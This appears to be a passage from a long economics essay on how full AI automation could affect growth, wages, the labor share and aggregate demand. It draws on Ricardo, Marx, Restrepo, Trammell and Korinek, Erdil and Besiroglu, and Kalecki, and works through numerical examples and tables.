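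These class boundaries shift as machines replace workers, because each remaining worker needs more equipment. If that equipment costs $5 million per worker, the former employer with $200,000 has enough to work for themselves only 4% of the time and would have to work for someone else the other 96%. Under full automation, nobody hires or sells labor, so Roemer's classes disappear, but the differences in wealth that produced them remain.

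Some Marxists think Roemer's definition of exploitation leaves out power. Chinnock and colleagues cite the philosopher G. A. Cohen among those who hold that exploiters use the power their property gives them to take the fruits of other people's labor. *How exploiters dominate* (Vrousalis, 2019) argues that exploitation is a form of domination. If exploitation requires taking the fruits of others' labor, the owners of a fully automated economy would exploit nobody, since they would take nobody's work. But the 90 people without machines would depend on the ten owners for food, and the owners would not need them for anything.

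## How fast would an automated economy grow in mainstream models?

Steedman's hypothetical economy could expand by 31.73% a year once nobody worked in it. Mainstream economists' estimates of how fast a real economy would grow as machines took over its work range from about 2.5% a year to more than 30%. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about the work that machines can't yet do.

### Why saving can't sustain growth today

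Since the Industrial Revolution, output per person in rich countries has grown by about 2% a year, while the labor share has stayed roughly constant. In the standard explanation, a shortage of workers limits growth, because people can use their savings to build more machines but not to add more workers.

Suppose output is *Y* = *K*^0.4 × (*BL*)^0.6, where *B* measures how much technology lets each worker do. In this Cobb-Douglas case, the elasticity of substitution is 1 and capital always earns 40% of income. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 32%, so each new machine adds less than the one before.

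If people save a share *s* of output *Y*, and a share *d* of capital *K* wears out each year, capital grows at the rate *sY/K* − *d*. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a US economy with capital worth 3.5 years of output, annual wear of 5% and growth of 2%. These figures imply a saving rate of 24.5%, because 24.5% ÷ 3.5 − 5% = 2%.

If people suddenly saved twice as much, capital would grow by 9% in the first year. But output would grow more slowly than capital, so each year's saving would add a smaller percentage to the capital stock. Once capital was worth seven years of output, growth would return to 2%. Output would end up about 59% higher than otherwise, but only better technology or more workers could keep it growing.

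### When capital can replace labor

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in 2025, begin with the simplest kind of automation, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

Here *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Putting this formula into the growth rate of capital gives

growth of capital = *sA* + *sBL/K* − *d*

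The middle term, the workers' contribution, shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates, so the growth rates of capital and output both approach *sA* − *d*. This is the growth rate in the AK model, where output is proportional to capital and saving alone sustains growth. The labor share falls toward zero because the workers' output *BL* stays the same while *AK* keeps growing.

For example, if a machine produces its own cost in a year, *A* is 1. With a saving rate of 24.5% and 5% wear, the economy grows by 19.5% a year and doubles in less than four years. The table shows how much depends on *A*:

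| Machines built per machine per year, *A* | Time for a machine to produce its own cost | Growth if people save 24.5% | Growth if people save 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | −0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 7.3% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 year | 19.5% | 45% |
| 1.43 | 8.4 months | 30% | 66% |

Replacing workers is therefore not enough for fast growth. In the economy that Korinek and colleagues describe, an extra unit of capital earns 11.5% a year before depreciation. If machines replaced workers but produced only 11.5% of their cost each year, saving 24.5% of income would not be enough to replace them as they wore out. To sustain growth, they would have to produce more than 20.4% of their cost each year, which is the depreciation rate divided by the saving rate (*d/s*).

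Trammell and Korinek give two reasons to expect machines to pass this point. Companies now profit most from inventions that make scarce workers more productive, but once machines can do the work, improving the machines is more profitable. Even if the machines never got cheaper, wages would eventually rise enough to make them worth buying, as long as people could build machines for every job at some price.

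### Steady growth and explosive growth

In the AK model, growth can be very fast, but its rate stays constant. Growth is explosive only if the rate keeps rising, which can happen if machines improve. Suppose *A* starts at 0.5 and rises by 5% a year, with saving and wear as before. The economy's annual growth rate is then 7.3% at first, 15% after ten years, 28% after twenty and 48% after thirty.

The other way is through increasing returns. Doubling the number of machines can double output, and improving their designs as well more than doubles it. People have to invent each design only once, however many machines use it. If a larger economy also spends more on research, its growth rate can rise with its size. Suppose growth starts at 5% a year and rises in proportion to output. The first doubling takes ten years, the next five and the next two and a half. Output becomes infinite after twenty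 years, which is impossible, so the formula must stop applying at some point.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI could set off this process. They call growth explosive when the world's output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in one year, so steady AK growth at 30% would also count.

Their argument from increasing returns uses an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that ideas are getting harder to find, with each doubling of US technology taking about three doublings of research effort. Even so, if AI could replace people throughout the economy, growth would accelerate as long as doubling all the machines raised output by more than about 60%. That condition is easy to meet, because building a second copy of every factory should come close to doubling output.

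They also show that growth could reach 30% without any new technology if companies could build digital workers cheaply enough. At 2023 prices, enough computing to match a human brain cost about $15,000 per worker, on a middling estimate of how much computing the brain does. At that cost, saving 20% of income would be enough. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, people would have to save their entire income. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, fast enough to make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

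### Automating production or research

Growth could be rapid even if machines only made goods and people still did all the research. The AK result doesn't depend on new inventions, and if researchers kept improving the machines at a steady rate, growth would accelerate.

Automating only research has a weaker effect in Trammell and Korinek's review. If AI does all the research but factories still need people, doubling technology doubles output and the research budget. But on Bloom's estimate, research effort has to rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate. The budget falls further behind what is needed, and growth slows. A growing population would prevent growth from stopping, but if it grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run annual growth in output per person only from about 0.33% to 0.5%.

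The slowdown might not come for a long time. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on this scale could also speed up the invention of machines that automate production, which would make the faster growth last.

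Bloom's estimate is also an average for the whole economy. Automating research alone can sustain growth only if each doubling of research effort yields at least one doubling of technology. Trammell and Korinek report estimates of about five doublings for semiconductors and more than one for software. AI that researched better AI might therefore speed itself up even if the rest of the economy could not.

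*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that growth depends on whether AI systems become more efficient or more capable. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, much as population growth adds human ones. If AI systems only became more capable, the number of researchers would stay fixed, which can't sustain exponential growth while ideas get harder to find. Research tasks that still needed people could also slow the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that shortages of data, or of chips to train models, run them and carry out experiments, could slow it too.

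Other economists doubt that research effort is what limits growth. If experiments have to happen one after another, more researchers can't speed them up much. And if companies do research to profit from new products, ever-faster invention would remove that incentive, because each product would become obsolete before it had earned back its research costs. In one model of this kind, automating part of the research process lowers growth.

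When both production and research are automated, these feedbacks reinforce each other. A larger economy builds more machines and does more research, and better technology makes every machine more productive. Trammell and Korinek find explosive growth in this case under most assumptions.

### Work that machines can't do

The main objection to all these results is that automation may never be complete. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled this in 2019 by assuming that output comes from many tasks that are gross complements. Abundant machines can do some of them, but only people can do the rest.

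Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ½ and machines are plentiful. Output is then proportional to 1/*f*², where *f* is the share of tasks that people still do. Halving *f* quadruples output, because each remaining task gets twice as much labor and half as many tasks hold back production. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2% a year. This could explain why centuries of automation have produced steady rather than explosive growth.

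The tasks that people still do are bottlenecks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of one more unit of it. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks and shows that, if no amount of computing could automate them, people could keep doing them even when computing is unlimited.

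Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links and measure how much they mattered in the past. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity (output relative to the combined amount of capital and labor) would have grown 87% less by 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, so growth came mainly from moving work from people to machines. The 87% is a rough figure because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic".

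Their projections depend on how quickly AI removes the weak links. If the historical pattern continues, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) illustrates a weak link with matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though people still decide which matrix to invert.

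Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links. Growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth to be less constrained, reaching at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner.

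Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks limit output but point out how high the limit can be. The table uses their formula to show how many times output could multiply if machines became unlimited in every task except those that only people can do:

| Share of tasks that only people can do | Elasticity of ½ | Elasticity of ⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 8 |
| 10% | 100 | 32 |
| 5% | 400 | 89 |
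| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is relevant to the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that checking AI's work will be the final weak link, and that even 1% human oversight would prevent a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time. That may be right, but output could still grow a thousandfold or more under that constraint. The larger figures in the table also require enormous numbers of machines. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could grow at most tenfold, even with no bottlenecks.

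The growth rate depends on how long the increase takes as well as on its size. A hundredfold rise in output means growth of more than 30% a year if it happens within 17 years, but only 5.9% a year if it takes 80. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation would be so gradual. They also argue that even a steady pace of automation would bring rapid growth near the end, because removing the last bottlenecks raises output the most. With an elasticity of ½, output quadruples when the human share of tasks falls from 100% to 50%, and also when it falls from 10% to 5%. If machines took over one percentage point of tasks a year, the first quadrupling would take 50 years, with growth of 2.8% a year, and the second would take five years, with growth of 32% a year.

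*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

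Automation could also leave people as a bottleneck only in making consumer goods, while machines build other machines without help. If machines and workers are gross complements in making consumer goods, consumption grows only as fast as the workers' productivity. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with a capital share of 40%, a machine stock growing 30% a year would raise consumption by 12% a year, and the labor share in consumer goods would stay at 60%.

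### Land, energy and delays

Natural resources could also limit growth, since the supply of land is fixed. Trammell and Korinek note that resources currently receive less than 5% of income. If their share stayed at 5% and technology improved by 1% a year, a fully automated economy would eventually grow by 1% ÷ 0.05, or 20% a year. This growth would be steady rather than explosive, but more than ten times as fast as when labor still limits growth.

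Growth could take a long time to speed up, however. If automated production started with today's output per unit of capital and a saving rate of 24.5%, the economy would grow by about 3% in the first year, 6% a year after fifty years and 10% a year after a century. For growth to reach 20% a year within a few decades, the machines would have to be far more productive from the start, or technology would have to improve much faster.

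Resources could also become a tighter limit as the economy grows. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the sunlight reaching the Earth, but if energy use grew by 30% a year, it would match that sunlight in about 32 years. Built-up land covers about 1.5% of the habitable surface, and if it grew at the same rate, it would cover all of it in 16 years. Better technology could ease both limits. Resource limits therefore give little reason to doubt that very fast growth could last a decade, but strong reason to doubt that it could last a century.

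Power plants, factories and chip plants also take years to build, which could slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that delays of a few years between investing and getting the machines would lower growth only slightly. No country has sustained growth of 30% a year. They reply that China sustained around 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, but China was copying technology and equipment that already existed elsewhere, so its record is only a partial guide.

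After weighing these objections and others, such as regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu thought growth of 30% this century was about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all work. Most later research has questioned whether, and how soon, AI could do so.

### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for a research institute at Anthropic, model the years to 2030. In their model, the gain from AI depends on how much work AI can do, how much of that work people use it for, and how much it saves each time. In the middle scenario, AI can do 30% of the work in the economy, people use it for 40% of that, and it cuts the cost by about a third. Total factor productivity then rises by about 3%, and output rises by more because higher returns attract more investment.

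| In 2030 | No AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP above its path without AI | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Capital stock above its path without AI | 0% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

These are illustrations, and the paper attaches no probabilities to them. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so physical work remains a bottleneck, and it also leaves out the possibility that research improves AI. As a result, faster research adds very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably too low.

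The 15.4% growth rate in the extreme scenario comes from AI taking over a lot of work within a few years. Unlike the steady rate in the AK model, it would fall once AI had taken over all the work it could, unless robots or better AI kept the process going. It also depends on how quickly companies can build data centers and other capital. GDP in 2030 would be 32% above its path without AI in this scenario, but 21% above if capital were much slower to expand and 43% above if capital could expand without any rise in cost.

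Current data can't show which of the three scenarios is most accurate. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion and found that growth wasn't rising and the capital share had risen only modestly. Trammell and Korinek report that extending his analysis to 2025 doesn't change these conclusions. All three scenarios fit this record because they start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027.

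AI systems have improved much faster than the economy has grown. Trammell and Korinek cite an analysis by METR, which evaluates AI models, finding that the length of tasks AI systems could handle was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which also suggests rapid improvement, although the company based this partly on what it expected of future models.

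Better AI models raise output only as far as people use them. Suppose AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only 20% of the work it could do, as in the modest one. Total factor productivity would then rise by roughly 5% by 2030, compared with 13% in the extreme scenario. Trammell and Korinek add that if research is automated first, economic statistics may give little warning of the acceleration that follows. This makes their theory hard to test in advance, because it predicts ordinary growth figures just before the acceleration.

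### Machines that more than reproduce themselves

Steedman's economy without workers is an AK economy. At his prices, machines worth 3.152 consumption goods produce new machines of the same value plus one consumption good, for a total of 4.152. This makes *A* 4.152 ÷ 3.152, or 1.3173. His machines last one year, so *d* is 1, and the rate of profit is *A* − *d*, or 31.73%. If owners consume the whole surplus, they save 3.152 out of every 4.152, about 76%, and the growth rate, *sA* − *d*, is zero. Growth equals the rate of profit, as in von Neumann's result, when they save everything.

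In both theories, profit without workers requires machines to produce more than it takes to replace them. In the AK model, this means that *A* must exceed *d*. In Steedman's example, a run of the hardware process must make more than the 5.75 units of hardware it uses up directly and indirectly.

Growth requires more than this, because owners consume part of the output. If machines wear out at 5% a year, a workerless economy makes a profit as soon as *A* exceeds 5%. But if owners save 24.5% of output, the economy grows only when *A* exceeds 20.4%. Between those two values, owners would earn a profit each year but consume so much that their stock of machines shrank.

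Sraffians have long objected to mainstream models that treat capital as a single quantity, *K*, because adding up different machines requires prices, and prices change when wages do. This objection does not apply to an economy without workers, because there are no wages to change the prices.

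## What would happen to wages and jobs?

Fast growth would not necessarily benefit people who live by working. Economists were already arguing about this in 1821, when Ricardo withdrew his earlier view that machines benefit every class. He still thought they benefited landlords and capitalists but now believed they often harmed workers.

### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo first assumed that workers who lost their jobs to a machine would soon find others, because the capital that had employed them still existed and its owner would want to use it. He later realized that the capital could take a form that employed far fewer people, and explained how in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

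In Ricardo's example, a capitalist who produces food and other necessities has £20,000 of capital. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, or 10% of the capital. The next year, half the workers build a machine while the other half keep producing necessities. The capitalist ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After the capitalist takes the usual £2,000 profit, only £5,500 remains to pay workers.

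| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | £0 | £7,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Yearly profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Yearly output of necessities | £15,000 | £7,500 |

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist is as rich as before but can now pay only 42% of the old wage bill. Output has halved to £7,500, but the capitalist has no reason to mind, because that covers the smaller wage bill and the same profit. Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery was not simply prejudice.

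Workers can lose even if output doesn't fall. Ricardo also imagined a farmer with 100 men who finds that the food that supports 50 of them could feed horses instead, and that the farm would then grow more. He makes the switch, and the 50 men have to find work elsewhere. *Technology, Capital and Skills* (Krugman, 2026) describes Ricardo's discovery as capital-biased technological change, which raises the demand for capital and reduces the demand for labor. Such change can lower wages even while the economy grows.

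Ricardo's main example works only under assumptions he did not state. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, show that his figures hold if, for instance, the machine is useful only on land better than the worst in use. The rate of profit then stays at 10%, and any extra output goes to landlords as higher rent. If rents rose by £8,250 and landlords spent all of it on handmade goods, that would cover £7,500 of wages plus 10% profit, enough to replace every lost job.

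### McCulloch's protest

McCulloch was dismayed by the new chapter. In a letter in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, he argued that nobody builds a machine unless it makes goods cheaper, and that cheaper goods benefit everyone. Ishii (2018) explains in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* that this view became known as the compensation theory. According to this theory, when cotton becomes cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and both create jobs for the workers the machine replaced.

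Ricardo replied with the example of a cloth-maker who produces 10,000 yards a year at £2 a yard, using 9,000 yards to pay for labor and keeping 1,000 as profit. A machine that ties up the same capital produces only 3,000 yards, but the owner keeps 1,500 of them. Even if the price falls to £1 10s., his profit rises from £2,000 to £2,250. Cloth is cheaper, but fewer people have wages to buy it with.

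McCulloch answered that the price of cloth could not fall when there was so much less of it to sell. Ricardo conceded that the price might rise for a while, but said this would not help the workers who had lost their jobs. Later neoclassical economists objected that a competitive market would not let total output shrink. Ricardo had suggested one reason in 1820. If the first steam engine pushed wages down, the next employer would have no reason to buy one. But this saves jobs only by cutting pay, so machines could still harm workers.

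Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought that inventions arrive gradually, so owners would mostly buy machines with new savings rather than with the capital that already paid wages. Cheaper goods would help owners save more, and the extra capital would eventually employ as many people as before. Landlords and capitalists might also hire more servants. If a country rejected machines, its capital would move abroad and employ nobody at home, whereas machines used at home would still need people to build and run them.

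Most of these reasons weaken as automation advances, because new savings create jobs only if new capital still needs workers. Demand for servants could last longer, but only while the rich prefer human ones. In a letter to McCulloch on 30 June 1821, Ricardo wrote that if machines did all the work, there would be no demand for labor, and "nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist".

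Twelve days earlier, he had written that engines supplied ready-made by God and working without human help would harm no class. The two letters are consistent if everyone can use the free engines, but only people who can afford to buy or hire the machines in the second letter can use those.

### The reserve army

Marx agreed that machines displace workers but rejected the compensation theory. He argued that jobs in machine-building could not make up for the jobs lost, because a machine that took as much labor to build as it saved would not be worth buying. Only a growing economy could re-employ the displaced workers. Until it did, they joined what he called the reserve army of labor, people without steady work whom employers hire in booms and whose competition for jobs keeps wages down.

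Re-employing displaced workers becomes harder as the organic composition of capital rises, meaning that a smaller share of capital pays wages. If half of all capital pays wages, £100 of capital supports £50 of wages. If a tenth does, it takes £500 to support the same wages, and if a hundredth does, it takes £5,000. If the share fell from a half to a tenth over 50 years, capital would have to grow by 3.3% a year to keep the wage bill steady. If it fell from a tenth to a hundredth in 20 years, capital would have to grow by 12.2% a year. Cheaper machines slow the fall, because wages then make up a larger part of each £100 than they otherwise would.

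Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, concludes that the reserve army becomes a lasting surplus population because new industries automate sooner and booms end sooner, leaving less time to rehire displaced workers. Moraitis expects more people to move between short-lived, badly paid jobs or end up in the informal economies of fast-growing cities, but does not expect robots to eliminate most jobs at once. In this account, rising productivity itself slows the economy, since companies have to sell ever more goods to earn the same profit.

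Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, uses Marx's idea of a reserve army of labor to argue that mass unemployment is unlikely under capitalism, though insecure work is not. A large reserve army makes labor cheap, which weakens the incentive to buy expensive robots, and employers find new ways to profit from cheap workers.

Both readings predict poor jobs but disagree about how many there will be. Cheap labor holds back automation only as long as people will work for less than a machine costs. If a robot could do a job for $2 an hour, a worker would have to accept less than $2 an hour to keep that job.

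### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work at some cost. The amount of any task that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is the human work spent on the task, *Q* is the compute, and *α* is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Before AI can do a task at all, *α* is infinite. Restrepo assumes that it eventually becomes finite for every task and that total compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, *Q* also includes the energy that the machines use. For work in which people value a human touch, such as therapy, Restrepo assumes that enough extra compute can make up for its absence.

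For example, suppose a house needs one design and one build, and one worker can do either in a month. AI needs a quarter of a unit of compute for a design and one unit for a build, so a house takes 1.25 units. A worker saves one unit of compute by building but only a quarter by designing, so the worker builds. With *Q* units of compute per worker, the economy produces (*Q* + 1)/1.25 houses per worker each month.

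| Compute per worker | Houses per month | Worker's wage, in houses | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 9 | 8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 99 | 80 | 0.8 | 1% |

The wage stays at 0.8 of a house because that is how much one more unit of compute would add to output. No employer would pay a builder more than it costs to have a machine do the job. Restrepo proves that this result holds for any number of tasks, as long as doubling both compute and workers doubles output. In the long run, output rises linearly with compute, people earn the value of the compute their work saves, and labor's share of income approaches zero.

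Comparative advantage does not prevent this. In Ricardo's theory of trade, two countries can both gain by specializing, even if one is better at making everything. The worker in the example likewise specializes in what machines do least well. But if the machines only designed houses, the economy could never build more than one a month per worker, however much compute it had. The machines therefore have to build as well, and the cost of building with machines sets the worker's wage. Restrepo points out that the same thing happens in Ricardo's theory when one country is much larger than the other. The large country makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price.

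The outcome could differ for what Restrepo calls supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance. The amount of this work can stay fixed without holding back growth or making the work ever more valuable. Some of it might be done only by people, but they would earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise machines would take over. These jobs could therefore last a long time without their wages ever catching up with the growth of output.

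When the labor share would fall depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion people do between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing as all the computers can. If computer capacity doubled every year, it would match that of human brains in about 16 to 23 years. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, the labor share would then be about one half. If it took less, the share would fall to that level sooner.

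### Would workers gain?

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as before. If they produced more there than they earned in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they can't have been earning less than before. In the housing example, a worker without AI would split the month between designing and building and finish half a house. With AI, the wage is 0.8 of a house.

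This compares an economy with advanced AI to one without any. In *Discussion*, published alongside Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's workers already use some automation and could lose when it spreads further. The housing example supports their objection. Suppose AI can already design houses but can't build them, and the economy has 9 units of compute per worker. Designs are practically free because designing needs far less compute than is available. Each worker builds one house a month and earns its whole value. If AI then learns to build, monthly output per worker rises from one house to eight, while the monthly wage falls from the value of one house to 0.8 of a house.

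Restrepo's model also produces this loss. A group's wage drops suddenly if its last irreplaceable task becomes automatable when compute is already plentiful. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition, although some groups temporarily lose income. The workers most at risk are therefore those who earn a premium because AI can do all the work that complements theirs but not their own.

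Thompson and colleagues make three other objections:

- Customers may insist on a person for some work, such as sport, as Milanovic also argued. Thompson and colleagues accept that output could still grow without limit if machines did enough of the other work.
- Competition may not set wages. The owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to pay workers less than the value of what they produce.
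- Compute may become scarce or remain expensive. The annual fall in the price of microprocessors, adjusted for quality, slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

The last objection affects the timing more than the outcome. The price figures are old and cover ordinary processors, and AI computing capacity has grown quickly since. The vision study may not apply to general-purpose AI models, because their developers can spread the cost over many more tasks.

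### When wages fall

Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation of production, because output would grow rapidly while labor's share of it fell steeply. The result depends on natural resources, returns to scale and the direction of technical change.

Natural resources matter because machines compete with people for them, as the horses did for food on Ricardo's farm. Restrepo concedes that the argument about an AI-free zone fails here, since the people in the zone would have to buy land and energy at prices that the AI economy had driven up. Suppose machines and people are perfect substitutes, the supply of land is fixed, and landowners always receive the same share of income. If the total work done by machines and people grows a hundredfold, the wage changes as follows:

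| Land's share of income | Change in wage | Improvement in technology needed to prevent the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | None |
| 5% | −21% | 26% |
| 20% | −60% | 151% |

Because resources still receive less than 5% of income, a modest improvement in technology would be enough to protect wages. That could change if land or energy became much scarcer relative to machines and took a larger share.

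Returns to scale can help workers, because a larger economy produces more inventions, which can more than offset the scarcity of land. But workers benefit only if the inventions also make their own work more valuable. If companies improve only the machines, pay stops growing. At the historical growth rate of about 2% a year, pay would have doubled in 35 years, so workers could end up earning far less than they expected without taking a pay cut.

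In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, because output per hour can grow by more than enough to make up for the smaller share. They estimate that a falling share would raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied, and that the fall in the US share accounted for 16% of real wage growth there between 1954 and 2019.

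Those estimates depend on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, a lower labor share raises wages if the share multiplied by the natural logarithm of capital per hour is greater than 1. With a share of 60% and $180 of capital per hour, the result is 3.1, so predicted wages rise. If the same capital is written as 0.18 thousand dollars, the result is negative, so predicted wages fall. It is still true that pay can rise while labor's share falls, but Autor and Kausik add that this doesn't apply if the share falls because companies have gained market power.

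### Pay and jobs so far

The US labor share is at a record low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, using a different official measure.

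Most of this decline came before modern AI. The labor share of business income outside farming fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Economists have also blamed globalization, weaker unions, an aging population and the growth of dominant companies. The recent lows fit Restrepo's prediction, but they also fit a continuation of these older trends.

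The evidence on jobs is mixed. Liu cites research finding that generative AI took work from online freelancers and lowered their incomes. Between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2023, ads for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by 45%, and ads for finance jobs fell by 32%. Yet the US labor force grew by 4 million between the end of 2022 and September 2024.

AI may not be the main reason for the fall in job ads. Higher interest rates could have caused a similar fall, as could a correction after companies overhired during the pandemic recovery. The growth of the labor force can't show that displaced workers found the new jobs McCulloch would have expected, because the labor force includes people who are looking for work.

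Ricardo expected owners to buy machines mostly with new savings, which suggests that hiring would slow before layoffs rose. If companies spend on AI instead of adding staff, people looking for their first job lose out first, and layoff figures don't count them.

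## Who would buy the output if wages vanished?

Workers are also customers, so if wages vanished, firms might have nobody to sell to. Milanovic therefore expects full automation to end profit in mainstream theory as well as in Marx's, unless a huge redistribution gives people who don't work the money to buy the output.

The argument about missing buyers is a form of underconsumption theory, which holds that capitalism falls into crisis because workers can't afford what it produces. Marx leaned toward this view in places, and Sweezy (1970), in *The Theory of Capitalist Development*, quotes a passage in which he traces all real crises to the "poverty and restricted consumption of the masses". The growth models that predict rapid expansion under automation avoid the problem by assuming that all savings are invested.

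### Kalecki's identity

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki (1971), in *Selected Essays on the Dynamics of the Capitalist Economy 1933-70*, worked out where profits come from in an economy with no government, no foreign trade and no saving by workers. Every payment for output is someone's income, so total income equals total spending:

profits + wages = investment + owners' consumption + workers' consumption

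Workers spend all their wages, so wages and workers' consumption cancel out:

profits = investment + owners' consumption

Profits here include the money set aside for depreciation, and investment includes replacing worn-out machines. Kalecki argued that owners' spending determines their profits, because owners can decide how much to spend but not how much to earn. When one owner spends, another receives the money, so owners as a group get back what they spend.

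If wages are zero, investment is 60 and owners' consumption is 40, then profits are 100, and the owners buy the whole output of 100 from each other. Steedman's economy without workers works the same way, with the owners buying all the new machines and the consumption good.

Milanovic is therefore wrong that profit must be zero without wages. A reader commenting on his essay made the same point, citing Kalecki and suggesting that, after an initial shock, the economy could stabilize again on owners' consumption alone.

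Now suppose the machines can still produce 100, but the owners plan to invest 20, consume 30 and keep the other 50 as cash. Owners receive only what other owners spend, which is 50. Profits therefore fall to 50, the owners as a group add nothing to their cash, and half the machines stand idle. Prices could fall instead until 50 bought the whole output, but that would hurt owners with debts and give everyone a reason to delay buying.

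The accounting identity holds in both cases, so it proves that demand can be sufficient without wages, but not that it will be.

### How much owners would have to spend

Falling wages make it harder to sell everything. If wages are 60% of income and owners spend 100, output is 250, because workers spend their wages on the other 150. If the labor share then falls and owners spend no more than before, their profits stay at 100. Kalecki pointed out that output shrinks until the owners' larger share of it equals 100.

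| Labor share | Output that owners' spending of 100 supports | Owners' spending needed to sell an output of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 250 | 100 |
| 40% | 167 | 150 |
| 10% | 111 | 225 |
| 0% | 100 | 250 |

As wages disappear, owners have to spend two and a half times as much to keep the same machines busy, and more if the machines multiply. Kalecki thought owners' personal consumption responds little to their profits, so most of the increase would have to come from investment. But he also thought each new factory tends to make the next less attractive, because it competes with existing ones. New technology can offset this by giving owners who invest today an advantage over those who invested earlier, which would help as long as AI kept improving quickly.

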